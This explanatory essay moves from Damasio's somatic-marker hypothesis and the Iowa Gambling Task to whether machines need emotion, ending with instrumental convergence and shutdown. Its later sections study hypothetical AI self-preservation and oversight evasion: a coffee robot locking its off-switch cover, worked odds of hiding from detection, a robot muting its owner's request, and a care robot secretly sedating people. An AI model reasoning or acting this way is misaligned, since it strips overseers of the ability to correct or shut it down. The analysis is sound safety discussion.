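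*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies and combined the results of 15. People who sweated more in anticipation tended to play better, but the correlation was only 0.22, which means that differences in sweating account for about 5 per cent of the differences in performance. Researchers reported following standard procedures in only a few of the studies. The connection is probably real, but far too weak to suggest that sweating, or whatever it reflects, is the main difference between good and bad players. The correlation also doesn't show that the bodily response causes the good choices.

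### A habit that is hard to break

The order of the cards suggests another explanation for the patients' losses. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists that order. Deck B pays $100 for each of the first eight cards and charges nothing, and then the ninth card costs $1,250. A player has to learn that B is good and then unlearn it, which psychologists call reversal learning.

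People with damage in this part of the brain are often bad at adjusting when the rewarded choice changes. In one test, patients won points by touching one pattern on a screen and lost points by touching another. When the experimenters swapped the patterns, the patients could report that the rule had changed, but they kept touching the old pattern. This looks much like the behavior of the three patients who knew which decks were bad and kept choosing them.

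Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah then reordered the cards so that decks A and B no longer looked good at the start, but kept the same wins and losses. In this version, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that they cannot weigh uncertain options without emotional markers, since the reordered game is just as uncertain.

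Bechara and colleagues replied that breaking a habit requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They also pointed out that many of their patients, like Elliot, do very well on the Wisconsin test, which requires people to abandon a rule that used to work. The patients also leave a bad deck after a heavy loss, but they return to it sooner than other people do.

The point about the Wisconsin test does suggest that an inability to switch is not the whole problem. The argument about the "stop" signal is less convincing. If any signal that ends a losing habit counts as emotional, the hypothesis is true almost by definition, and a very simple computer program could have emotions.

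### Deciding without a racing heart

If bodily reactions guide decisions, people whose brains receive less information from their bodies should decide badly. Dunn and colleagues review several tests of this. People with spinal cord injuries at the neck played the card game as well as healthy people. Six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops the nerves from producing normal bodily reactions such as changes in heart rate, played better than healthy people. In a study that appeared only as a conference abstract, 20 people with nerve damage that reduces signals from the body played slightly worse than healthy people.

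Damasio's supporters can answer that some signals still reach the brain, perhaps through hormones or the muscles of the face, or that the brain uses its as-if loop instead. Either may be true, but it would be almost impossible to find a patient who had lost all of these routes and could still play cards, so this part of the hypothesis is very hard to disprove.

If a simulated reaction in the as-if loop works as well as a real one, then to make decisions a machine would need some way to represent how good or bad each option is, but it would not need a body that reacts.

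There is better evidence that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex supplies this. In a study of 344 people with brain damage, poor results on the card game were associated mainly with damage there, whereas problems with planning and control were associated with damage to other frontal areas. Schneider and Koenigs also describe patients whose simple preferences are unstable. A healthy person who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums will generally choose an apple over a plum, but these patients are less consistent. In another experiment, they kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. They seem to have trouble keeping track of what things are worth to them, which could explain both the two hours spent choosing a restaurant and the return to deck B.

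Losing some emotional influence can even improve decisions. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that these patients make better decisions than healthy people on certain tasks. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage*, a study of 17 patients and 33 healthy people, reports another such advantage. Emotion generally helps people decide, but a particular emotion can lead them to a worse choice.

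### What Elliot implies about machines

Elliot started a business and a new relationship within a few years of his operation, though much of what he did went badly. The Edge essay therefore describes him poorly when it says that he could not make decisions or take action, and when it compares a machine without feelings to a depressed person who never gets out of bed. That description much better fits the people with basal ganglia damage who sit in one place until somebody prompts them. If an emotionless machine would behave like Elliot, its owners should expect it to make bad decisions and should not count on it to stay still.

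But his case is a limited guide to what a machine needs. His injury shows that a human brain relies on signals of value that are closely tied to emotion, and that knowledge and reasoning can't fully replace them. A machine built differently might still rank its options without emotion.

A program could play the card game by a simple rule. It tries each deck once, keeps a running average of the results, and always takes the next card from the deck with the highest average. If it starts with deck B, that deck's average is $100 after eight cards. The ninth card brings the total to 900 − 1,250 = −$350, an average loss of about $39 a card, and the program moves to deck A. By the fifth card there, deck A has paid $500 and charged $450, so its average is down to $10. The averages for C and D never fall below $25 in their first ten cards, so the program moves to them and stays. It has no body and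 nothing like dread of deck B, and it plays better than Elliot did.

A defender of the Edge essay could call the running average a kind of wanting. But then "wanting" no longer means the visceral pang the essay describes, and machines already want in this sense, since a value function also estimates how well things will go.

The program does have an easy job, because the game scores each result in dollars. The essay is right that no obvious formula settles whether to have pizza or a burrito. Elliot had the most difficulty with choices like that, which come with no score, and a machine would need to get a score from somewhere before it could make them.

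## Would a capable machine need something that does the work of emotion?

A program playing the card game avoids most of the difficulties a machine would face in the world. It has one goal and no time limit, it learns the result of each choice immediately, and no card can damage it. Some researchers argue that a machine without these advantages would need something like emotion to interrupt it when it had many goals and little time, and to help it judge early on whether things were going well when results came late. Two neuroscientists think machines will develop humanlike intelligence only if they have bodies that can be harmed.

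These are mainly arguments about what emotion does. A machine could have a state that does the work of fear without feeling afraid.

### Too many goals and too little time

In 1963, the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that computers do not think as people do, partly because human thinking is bound up with emotion and usually serves several motives at once. Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, replied in 1967 by treating this as a design problem. He argued that a system that has many needs but does roughly one thing at a time must be able to stop when a result is good enough, and to drop a task when something more urgent comes up. Simon thought emotion was closely tied to the second ability. A loud bang, for example, interrupts whatever a person is doing, makes their heart race and turns their attention to the noise. He thought such interruptions were usually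 useful, and that experience changes what sets them off. A learner driver may tense up at every cyclist, while an experienced driver does so only when one swerves.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman and his colleague Monica Croucher developed this idea in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), which describes emotions as the product of interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something fulfils or violates one motive, or a person merely imagines that it has, this can disturb thinking prompted by other motives.

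*A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) sets out the conditions that make interruptions necessary. People have several motives that do not all derive from one overall goal. They can't plan for all these motives at once or be in two places at the same time. Their knowledge is incomplete, and some events happen too fast for them to think through. They need to notice such events while they are busy, but they would never finish anything if they attended to every event.

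Beaudoin and Sloman's solution is a filter. Each new goal gets a quick, rough score for how important and urgent it seems, which they call its "insistence". The goal gets attention only if its insistence is above a threshold, which can rise when the current task is very important. The scoring has to be rough because a careful assessment would use up the attention the filter is meant to protect. Rough scoring will therefore make mistakes, such as giving a low score to a serious problem that develops without obvious signs.

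The nursemaid that Boden described comes from this line of work. In Beaudoin and Sloman's version, the nursemaid is a machine that cannot move. It sits outside a nursery full of robot babies and sends instructions to simpler robots called nannies, which report what they see. Babies can fall into ditches or run out of battery. When they are crowded together, some of them start hitting the others, and the nursemaid has to isolate those until they lose the habit. An interruption might go like this, with invented scores out of ten:

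1. The nursemaid is working out how to move a baby that hits others to an empty play area. The threshold is 6.
2. A nanny reports that another baby's battery is half empty. The quick rule scores this at 3, so the nursemaid carries on planning. The goal can come up again later.
3. A second nanny reports a baby close to a ditch. The rule scores this at 9, and the planning stops.
4. The nursemaid now assesses the new goal properly. The baby will reach the ditch in ten seconds, and a nanny with free arms can get there in six.
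5. The nursemaid sends that nanny and goes back to its plan. It first checks whether the plan still works, because the plan may have relied on the same nanny.

This is not obviously emotional. But suppose the nursemaid can't get there in time and the baby falls in. The nursemaid can do nothing more for that baby, so it should drop the goal. But if the quick rule keeps scoring the goal at 9, the goal will keep interrupting the nursemaid's plans for the other babies. In Sloman's theory, many human emotions are disturbances of this kind, in which a motive takes over a person's attention, or keeps threatening to, after the person has decided to attend to something else. He, Beaudoin and Ian Wright later analysed grief in this way. A bereaved man may sit down to work and find that his thoughts keep returning to someone he can no longer help.

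The argument for interrupts is convincing for any machine in the nursemaid's position. Faster computers would make the problem easier but would not remove it, because a nursemaid that can carry only one baby at a time can't carry two by thinking faster. A chess program is in a different position, because it has a single goal and its opponent has to wait for it to move. The more things an AI system has to look after that change while it works, the more it needs some form of interruption.

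But an interrupt is much less than an emotion. An ordinary computer interrupts what it is doing whenever somebody presses a key, and nobody considers that an emotion. Fear, as Adolphs defines it, also varies in strength, lasts for a while and can lead to different actions. A designer could make the nursemaid's response more like fear by lowering its threshold for an hour after every near miss, so that smaller problems would interrupt it. The result would resemble anxiety. It might save a baby near another ditch, but it would also make the nursemaid slower to finish its tasks.

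### Side effects of a busy mind

Sloman (1990), in *Emotions*, a message to an online discussion group, explains the argument he and Croucher made in *Why robots will have emotions*. Agents with limited resources and many changing motives need certain mechanisms to cope with an unpredictable world, and those mechanisms are "incidentally" capable of producing emotional states. This claim is narrower than the one the title suggests, that intelligence depends on emotion.

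Sloman later compared emotion to thrashing, which happens when a computer runs too many programs at once and spends most of its time switching between them. Any operating system that shares a computer between programs can thrash if the load is heavy enough, but it doesn't need to thrash in order to work. Sloman similarly thinks that intelligent agents need ways to shift attention between motives, and that these will sometimes produce emotions under pressure, but that the emotions themselves are not required.

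For the same reason, he rejected Damasio's inference from patients like Elliot, whose injury may have damaged something that both emotion and good decisions depend on.

Sloman and McCarthy both think that intelligence can do without emotions, but they disagree about how easily a designer can avoid them. McCarthy wanted a robot to weigh a danger against its other goals before it reacted, and the nursemaid often has no time to do that. A designer who agrees with McCarthy could still use a filter and try to make it block a goal that has become hopeless. That might prevent the robot's version of grief, but if the filter never let a blocked goal return, the robot might also give up on babies that the nannies could still save.

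Sloman separates having an emotion from feeling it. In his message, he writes that feeling an emotion takes extra mechanisms through which a system monitors itself. Some human emotions also involve the body, as when a person feels sick or is startled, so a machine would need a similar body or a simulation of one to have them in full. But he thinks an almost bodiless intelligence could be excited as it neared a deep mathematical discovery and sorrowful when the attempt failed. The claim about self-monitoring is the hardest part of his view to test. A program that counts how often it interrupts itself is monitoring itself in a small way but presumably feels nothing, so Sloman would need to explain what kind of monitoring feeling requires.

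### How disappointed is the robot?

An interrupt can signal that something needs attention, but a machine also needs a way to evaluate whether its current course is good. Many learning systems do this with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation.

Suppose a delivery robot is approaching a bridge on its usual route, and its value function estimates this situation at 5. The robot then finds the bridge closed. It receives no reward at that moment, and its value function estimates the new situation, with a barrier in front of it, at 2. If γ, which makes later rewards count for less, is 0.9, the standard correction is:

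reward + γV(next) − V(now) = 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2

Researchers call this number the temporal-difference error, because it comes from comparing estimates made at two times. If the robot corrects its estimates by a tenth of each error, the value of approaching the bridge falls from 5 to 4.68. If the robot keeps finding the bridge closed, the value will keep falling until another route looks better.

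Now suppose a second robot has received a report that the bridge may have collapsed, so it estimates the value of its situation at only 1. It meets the same barrier, which it also values at 2. Its error is 0 + 1.8 − 1 = +0.8. Both robots are in the same place, but the first had predicted a better outcome and the second a worse one. Disappointment depends on expectations in the same way, which is the main reason some researchers compare it to this kind of error.

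There is evidence linking this calculation to human moods. In a study published in 2014, Robb Rutledge and his colleagues had people play a gambling game, including more than 18,000 who played it on their phones. Players' reported happiness depended less on their total winnings than on whether recent results had beaten their expectations. In monkeys, some of the brain cells that release dopamine respond similarly, firing more when juice arrives unexpectedly and less when expected juice does not arrive.

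In 2018, Thomas Moerland, Joost Broekens and Catholijn Jonker surveyed attempts to give learning machines emotions. Some designers derived the emotion from rewards and value estimates, others from internal needs, such as a low battery, or from an assessment of the situation, such as how new it was. The emotion might then alter the reward, the speed of learning or the choice of action. In some robots, it only showed people how the robot was doing. Broekens has also proposed that joy and distress correspond to positive and negative temporal-difference errors, and hope and fear to errors that the agent anticipates. On his account, a robot is in a state like fear if it simulates its route before setting out and predicts that a bridge will be closed.

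Aviv Emanuel and Eran Eldar suggested a finer division in 2023. They think pleasure and pain evaluate outcomes, while happiness and sadness help people learn what outcomes to expect. Frustration evaluates one's own actions, and anger evaluates other people's. Desire, hope, fear and anxiety help with planning when the outcome is uncertain. On this scheme, the first robot's −3.2 is probably closer to sadness than to frustration, unless the robot could have taken a better road.

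A single error still only slightly resembles disappointment. It corrects an estimate in one step of a calculation, whereas a disappointed person may brood all afternoon and expect less from everything else. Eldar and colleagues have suggested that errors could have longer effects through mood, which they treat as a running average of recent errors. If three fruit trees in a row bear more than an animal expected, the spring was probably good, and a good mood will save the animal time if it makes the animal expect more from the fourth.

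This makes the state more like an emotion as Adolphs defines the term, because it lasts and influences behaviour in several situations, but this does not make the state a feeling.

### What a value function saves

Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, made a similar comparison in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*. He recalled reading about a man who had lost all emotion after a brain injury. The man remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function. Sutskever agreed that the counterpart of emotion in machine learning "should be some kind of a value function thing", though he thought no existing comparison was very good, because value functions were not then prominent in the field.

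If the man was Elliot or someone like him, Sutskever overstated the loss, since such patients still have some emotions. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* also says the man lost all his emotions, but emphasises that he remained fine in many ways. Elliot's test scores support that reading, though his bankruptcy supports Sutskever's.

Sutskever explained that a value function would let a model learn before it finishes a task. A model might work on a programming problem for a thousand steps and conclude that its approach is unpromising. Without a value function, it learns nothing from this conclusion until its final solution gets a score. A value function could use the conclusion immediately to discourage the decision to try that approach.

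Patel objected that a value function might be hard to learn. A programmer often pursues a wrong idea, then goes back and changes something, so a wrong step can be part of a good solution. Sutskever thought this objection showed a lack of faith in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and he expected value functions to be useful.

Sutskever also suggested that evolution hard-coded emotions that adjust the human value function. He thinks these emotions still work in a world so different from the one they evolved in because they are fairly simple. For example, a dislike of letting friends down is useful in both a forest and an office, whereas a complicated instinct for finding figs in one kind of forest would be useless in an office. Simple signals can also mislead people. Sutskever's example is hunger, which guides people badly when food is abundant, though he was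 not sure that hunger counts as an emotion.

Later in the interview, he conceded that a machine without a value function could do anything that a machine with one could, only more slowly. If he is right, a machine doesn't strictly need a value function, but the difference in speed can matter a great deal. A program can play a million games of chess overnight and learn from the final scores alone. A machine that manages the construction of a railway tunnel gets perhaps one result in five years, so it has to learn from signs of how the work is going or from other tunnel projects.

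Others doubt that formal comparisons of this kind explain much. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* warns against hasty formal theories of large, informal concepts such as intelligence, and cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "greedy reductionism". Beaudoin and Sloman had already given a more precise reason for doubt. A value function puts every situation on a single scale, but they argue that people's motives often do not fit on one. A woman who could spend Friday evening either swimming or visiting a lonely friend may have no common measure for health and friendship. If people had such a measure, their preferences would always be consistent, but they are not. People can also act on a reason without giving it a number. A committee member who will not tolerate unfair discrimination may oppose any proposal that involves it.

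An engineer could fairly reply that inconsistent preferences are a human fault and that machines are better off without them. But the engineer would then have to decide how many points an hour of swimming is worth compared with an hour of company.

### A built-in cost and a learned critic

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a machine with a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module, which scores those predictions. Designers would set the most basic part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, in advance, and it would stay fixed. It measures how bad the machine's condition is at a given moment, much as pain and hunger do in animals. The other part, the critic, learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. The machine looks for actions that keep the total cost low.

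For example, a robot might have to choose between crossing a hot foundry floor and going round it. Crossing uses little energy, so the immediate cost is 1, but the critic has learned that motors overheat there and predicts a later cost of 8. Going round uses more energy, so the immediate cost is 3, but the critic predicts a later cost of only 1. The totals are 9 and 4, so the robot goes round.

LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to immediate states such as pain and hunger, and the critic's predictions to emotions such as fear and elation. He thinks machines of this type will almost inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. This is compatible with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article he coauthored, which says that intelligence does not bring a survival instinct with it. In the 2022 design, people choose the costs. They could include one for a low battery or a dangerous temperature, and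 LeCun suggests costs of this kind. A robot with such a cost would protect itself to some extent because people had built that in.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to stay fixed so that learning cannot gradually change the machine's goals. But the critic does learn, so it raises the same problem as the evaluator in the Mars robot. Suppose technicians always switch the robot off before moving it to the foundry, where its motors overheat. The critic might learn to predict trouble whenever a technician reaches for the switch. The robot would then avoid technicians, even though its designers had included no cost for being switched off.

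LeCun's design gives good reason to think that a machine that plans for itself needs some way to score its present condition and its prospects. If "emotion" means no more than this, such machines need emotions. But the foundry robot's critic does less than an animal's fear, because it doesn't interrupt anything or keep the robot alert for the next hour. A designer could add those effects for a robot that needed them.

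### A machine with something to lose

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, then both at the University of Southern California, think machines also need to be vulnerable. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports on their 2019 proposal. In their view, a robot that people keep charged, connected and at a comfortable temperature is not at risk, so it has no use for feelings, which in living things signal that something needs attention. Man and Damasio would therefore build robots that have to maintain themselves.

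Man and Damasio base the design on homeostasis, the process that keeps a body's internal conditions within the range it needs. A robot made of soft materials full of electronic sensors could detect a cut in its skin that threatened the parts underneath, and start a repair. Deep learning would help it connect its internal condition with outside events, much as a network can connect lip movements with the sounds of speech. They expect a robot concerned for its own survival to invent solutions that nobody programmed, and to discover its basic goals instead of getting them from a designer. They think this could eventually lead to general intelligence, because they believe advanced human thought grew out of abilities that first evolved to keep bodies alive.

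Even if they are right about evolution, they have shown only one way to reach intelligence. Human hands evolved from fish fins, but an engineer building a robot hand does not have to start with a fin.

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had already shown in 2014 how homeostasis could supply a reward. Their formula first measures how far a body is from its ideal condition:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

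H stands for the body's condition as a whole. Each hᵢ is the level of one thing the body has to regulate, such as energy or temperature, and h*ᵢ is the ideal level. The fixed numbers n and m control how much worse a large deviation is than a small one. The reward for an action is the amount by which it brings the body closer to the ideal:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Take a robot that regulates only its energy and has an ideal level of 10. If n is 4 and m is 2, D is simply the square of the distance from 10. Each time the robot visits its charger, it gains three units:

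| Energy before | Energy after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | +27 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| 10 | 13 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The same amount of energy gives the robot a large reward when it is nearly empty and a negative reward when it is full, just as food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to one that has just eaten. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones, an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to its ideal state as it can over time. Such an agent can learn to act before its body moves away from that state. For example, alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, and rats given it repeatedly can learn to warm themselves up at a signal that comes before the dose.

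This gives a machine a reason to look after itself without a person scoring every action, though people still choose the ideal levels. But the formula does not explain feeling. A program could run the calculation on an invented number labelled "energy", and nobody would think the program was hungry. Man and Damasio can answer that the number must measure something real, so that the robot breaks down if the level gets too low, and that the robot must represent its condition in a way that lets it experience that condition. The first requirement is easy to meet. A phone measures its real battery, dims its screen to save power and stops working when the battery is empty. The second requirement would make the difference, but it assumes the experience that the theory was supposed to explain.

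### Does vulnerability make a machine more intelligent?

In 2022, Man and Damasio tested part of their claim about intelligence with Hartmut Neven of Google. They trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. In their homeostatic network, some images could increase or reduce the rate at which the artificial neurons learned, so recognising those images correctly affected the network's ability to keep learning. The researchers then kept changing which labels belonged to which images. The homeostatic network adapted to these changes better than ordinary networks did, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

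The result supports the modest claim that a network can cope better with change if what it recognises affects how it learns. An engineer might get a similar benefit by speeding up learning whenever mistakes become more common, without making the network vulnerable. The network also had no body, and its vulnerability was a set of numbers in a program. If the experiment supports the theory at all, it suggests that a machine would not need soft skin or anything else that could be physically damaged.

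Language models are stronger evidence against the larger claim. They have no bodies to keep in balance, yet by 2026 they write working software and solve mathematical problems that most people could not. Man and Damasio could reply that by general intelligence they meant the ability to deal with situations unlike any a system has met before. Sutskever's comments to Patel give them some support. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and described one that fixes a bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

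But models have improved since that interview, and Sutskever did not blame the lack of a body. He compared the models to a student who practises 10,000 hours for programming competitions and will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. That comparison suggests the problem is how developers train the models. A body would presumably help a machine learn to carry a tray across a crowded restaurant, but it is not clear how it would help one prove a theorem.

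### Could a robot have as much at stake as a rabbit?

Marshall's essay suggests a different problem for Man and Damasio, because even their soft robot might not have enough to lose. As Digi24 retells it, Marshall argues that for a rabbit, staying alive is the continuation of the constant work of rebuilding its body, not a separate result of that work.

Death irreversibly ends the activity that maintains an organism. A program can stop without such a loss, because someone can start it again later, on another computer if necessary. Marshall notes that even Harari, who disagrees with him about survival, admits that it isn't clear what death means for an AI.

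A robot that mends its own skin would be between the program and the rabbit. It would do some of its own repairs, but people or other machines would still make its skin, sensors and repair material. Marshall treats it as a separate question whether an AI could ever develop the organisation of a living thing, which produces and maintains itself.

If feeling depends on being as precarious as a rabbit, soft materials and sensors will not be enough. If it depends only on having some internal condition to protect, phones may already have feelings, which few people would accept. Man and Damasio need a reason to set the requirement somewhere in between. Marshall's point is much less of a problem for the claim that machines can be intelligent, because a program that does not rebuild itself can still learn and reach goals.

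If Man and Damasio's robots worked, they would have the concern for their own survival that Hawkins and McCarthy wanted designers to leave out. Science News compares these robots with those in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which must protect themselves unless this conflicts with protecting or obeying people. Man and Damasio propose two rules of their own, to feel good and to feel empathy. They argue that a robot would behave ethically if its feelings were necessarily linked to those of others.

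A care robot that felt better whenever the people around it seemed calm might comfort them, or it might secretly sedate them. Empathy is also unreliable when survival is at stake. Most people have it, but some still push past others to escape a burning theatre. Asimov's laws rank human safety above the robot's own, so a robot following them in that theatre would let the people out first. Man and Damasio's two rules, to feel good and to feel empathy, don't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

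## Can a goal make a machine protect itself without any emotion?

Man and Damasio would deliberately give robots a concern for their own survival. Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that many machines would protect themselves even without this, because doing so would help them achieve their other goals. This argument is the main objection to the claim that a machine will protect itself only if someone builds in a survival drive, and it does not depend on emotion. Someone who agrees with Hawkins that a machine could recognise danger without fearing it can still expect that machine to try to stop people from switching it off.

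Bostrom calls the wider idea "instrumental convergence". He thinks agents with very different final goals would benefit from some of the same instrumental goals, and that many are therefore likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine that designs bridges and one that writes advertisements could both use more computers.

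### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the best-known example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. He points out that the robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", a remark reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and that it values nothing else. If people leave it running, it succeeds with a probability of 0.9. There is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The robot can prevent this by locking a cover over its switch, which costs it 0.05 in time and energy. Its two options are worth:

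leave the switch alone: (1 − 0.3) × 0.9 = 0.63

lock the cover: 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85

The robot therefore locks the cover. No fear enters the calculation, and survival has no value of its own in it.

More generally, if p is the chance of success, q the chance that someone switches the robot off and c the cost of preventing this, the robot protects itself whenever

p × q > c

Here p × q is 0.27, so the robot would give up as much as 0.27 to keep running. If the chance of a shutdown fell below about 5.6 per cent, the robot would leave the switch alone because locking the cover would no longer be worthwhile.

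This kind of self-protection is very different from an animal's. Suppose the robot finds a shortcut past a furnace. The shortcut is so quick that nobody could switch the robot off on the way, and it gives a 0.95 chance of delivering the coffee, but the heat will destroy the robot's circuits a minute after it hands over the cup. The robot takes the shortcut because its chance of delivering the coffee would otherwise be only 0.85.

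### A judge that wants coffee

Hawkins finds it improbable that a machine would accept a first request and then ignore the next one, because he sees no reason why anyone would design it that way. Byrnes, who otherwise accepts much of Hawkins's account of the brain, replies with the two-part design from Hawkins's own tiger example, in which a planner proposes and a simpler part, which Byrnes calls the "Judge", scores the plans. Suppose the Judge currently gives high scores to plans that end with coffee, and the robot's owner decides that she would rather have tea:

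1. The robot sees its owner coming and predicts that she will ask for tea.
2. The planner works out what would follow. The robot would hear the request, start wanting tea and never fetch the coffee.
3. The Judge still scores plans by whether they produce coffee, so it gives this one a low score.
4. The planner tries again and proposes switching off the microphone. The robot would then not hear the request, and the coffee would arrive.
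5. The Judge gives this plan a high score, and the robot carries it out.

The robot ignored its owner, although nobody told it to, because it used its present goal to assess a future in which it would have a different goal.

Byrnes thinks designers should aim for a better goal, such as fetching coffee unless the owner says otherwise. But he points out that the Judge is too simple to capture what "otherwise" covers, and that nobody yet knows how to install a complicated goal precisely. He also worries that a separate safety device, such as one that blocks the robot from copying its own software, might work well only at first. A robot trying to copy itself would treat the device as an obstacle and could be much more intelligent than it.

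Some philosophers deny that a rational agent must protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that dropping a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. If a robot's goal changes from getting coffee to getting tea, it works towards coffee before the change and tea afterwards, so it never neglects its current goal.

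This is a good point about what rationality requires, but Byrnes's robot does not need rationality to require anything. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* suggests that AI systems may well choose actions to maximise something like

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t, V₀ is the value the system currently places on a state, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Because the formula applies today's values to every later time, a system that follows it will usually resist a change to those values. Whether a machine guards its goals therefore depends on how it evaluates the future. The Judge evaluates it this way. According to the reply, one reason to expect similar machines is that people are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that isn't.

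### Would anyone leave out the brakes?

The exchange in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* began in 2019, when LeCun posted a link to *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Russell replied in the comments with a simple decision problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person has some chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best solution includes pressing the button. Russell said this was true however small the chance, and that it required no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

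He was right about the emotions, but "however small" is true only if pressing the button has no downside. Zador argued that attacking people would be very dangerous for any robot that was not all-powerful, because they would retaliate. The coffee robot example supports his argument. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that somebody notices the locked cover and smashes the robot before it delivers anything. Locking the cover is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.49, and the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

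But this protection works only while the robot expects people to catch it. If the robot gets better at hiding what it does and the chance of being caught falls to 0.1, locking the cover is worth 0.76, and the robot locks it again. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its switch. In saying so, he accepted that a goal can lead to self-preservation. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

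LeCun replied that the robot's interest in survival ends when the coffee arrives. This is correct for a single cup, since the robot would then be giving up 0.05 for no benefit, but the argument is weaker if the robot's job is to bring coffee every morning. LeCun also said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. He compared such a machine to a car without brakes, which would be dangerous but which nobody would build. If problems appeared anyway, he said, people could change the machine's objective, which is much easier than changing a person's, or build a second machine to stop the first.

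His best argument was that people already manage powerful organisations in this way. Nobody writes perfect rules for companies, but governments notice the harm and change the law. He added that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

Russell thought the Facebook example supported his side, because the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people and later had to replace that objective. He also said that AI researchers routinely assume a fixed, known objective, so he thought people regularly build the kind of machine LeCun calls stupid.

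LeCun is right that people can usually correct an objective after they see what it does. Facebook could do so because its software did not anticipate the engineers' change and could not have stopped it. Byrnes's robot, however, anticipates the correction and can avoid it. LeCun's plan to fix mistakes as they appear is therefore most reliable for machines that cannot interfere with the repair, while his opponents are worried about machines that can.

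Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher in deep learning, thought the disagreement came down to whether people could give machines the right objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was not. Bengio was unsure that people could solve the problem but thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He also worried that even if the safeguards existed, a greedy or careless person might not use them.

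Early in the exchange, LeCun claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. The coffee robot's incentive to stay switched on is temporary, but its strength depends on the value of the goal it serves. If the delivery were worth 100 instead of 1, the robot would accept a loss of up to 27 to keep running.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Russell's example involves one goal in one situation. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how many goals would have the same effect. They represent the world as a set of states, such as "in the kitchen" or "switched off", and a goal as a reward function, which gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in every state. It is optimal for a reward function if no other policy would earn more reward.

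Imagine a robot at a charging dock. It can let somebody switch it off, or it can go into a hallway and from there settle permanently in either the kitchen or the office. Suppose the three places where it could end up have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in some order, and that the robot wants the highest average reward in the long run. There are six possible orders:

| Switched off | Kitchen | Office | Best place to end up |
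|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Office |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Kitchen |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Office |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Kitchen |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switched off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switched off |

In four of the six cases, the robot should avoid shutdown. Whenever shutdown is the best outcome, swapping its reward with the kitchen's produces a case in which the kitchen is best, so the cases that favour shutdown can never outnumber those that favour going elsewhere. The office adds more cases in which the robot should go elsewhere. The proof of the general result relies on the same kind of swap.

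Turner and colleagues write the result like this, with slightly different symbols:

P(the best end state is not "off") ≥most P(the best end state is "off")

The sign ≥most means that, of all the ways to rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the left side as the right. If the robot could settle in 999 other places and all the rewards were different, being switched off would be best in only one in 1,000 arrangements. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of outcomes that a dead one cannot. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, even though most are nothing like the game's real score.

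The paper also defines power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent could earn starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale whatever γ is. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. The hallway has a POWER of 2/3 because the robot can choose the better of two rooms, and the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

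### What the theorem assumes

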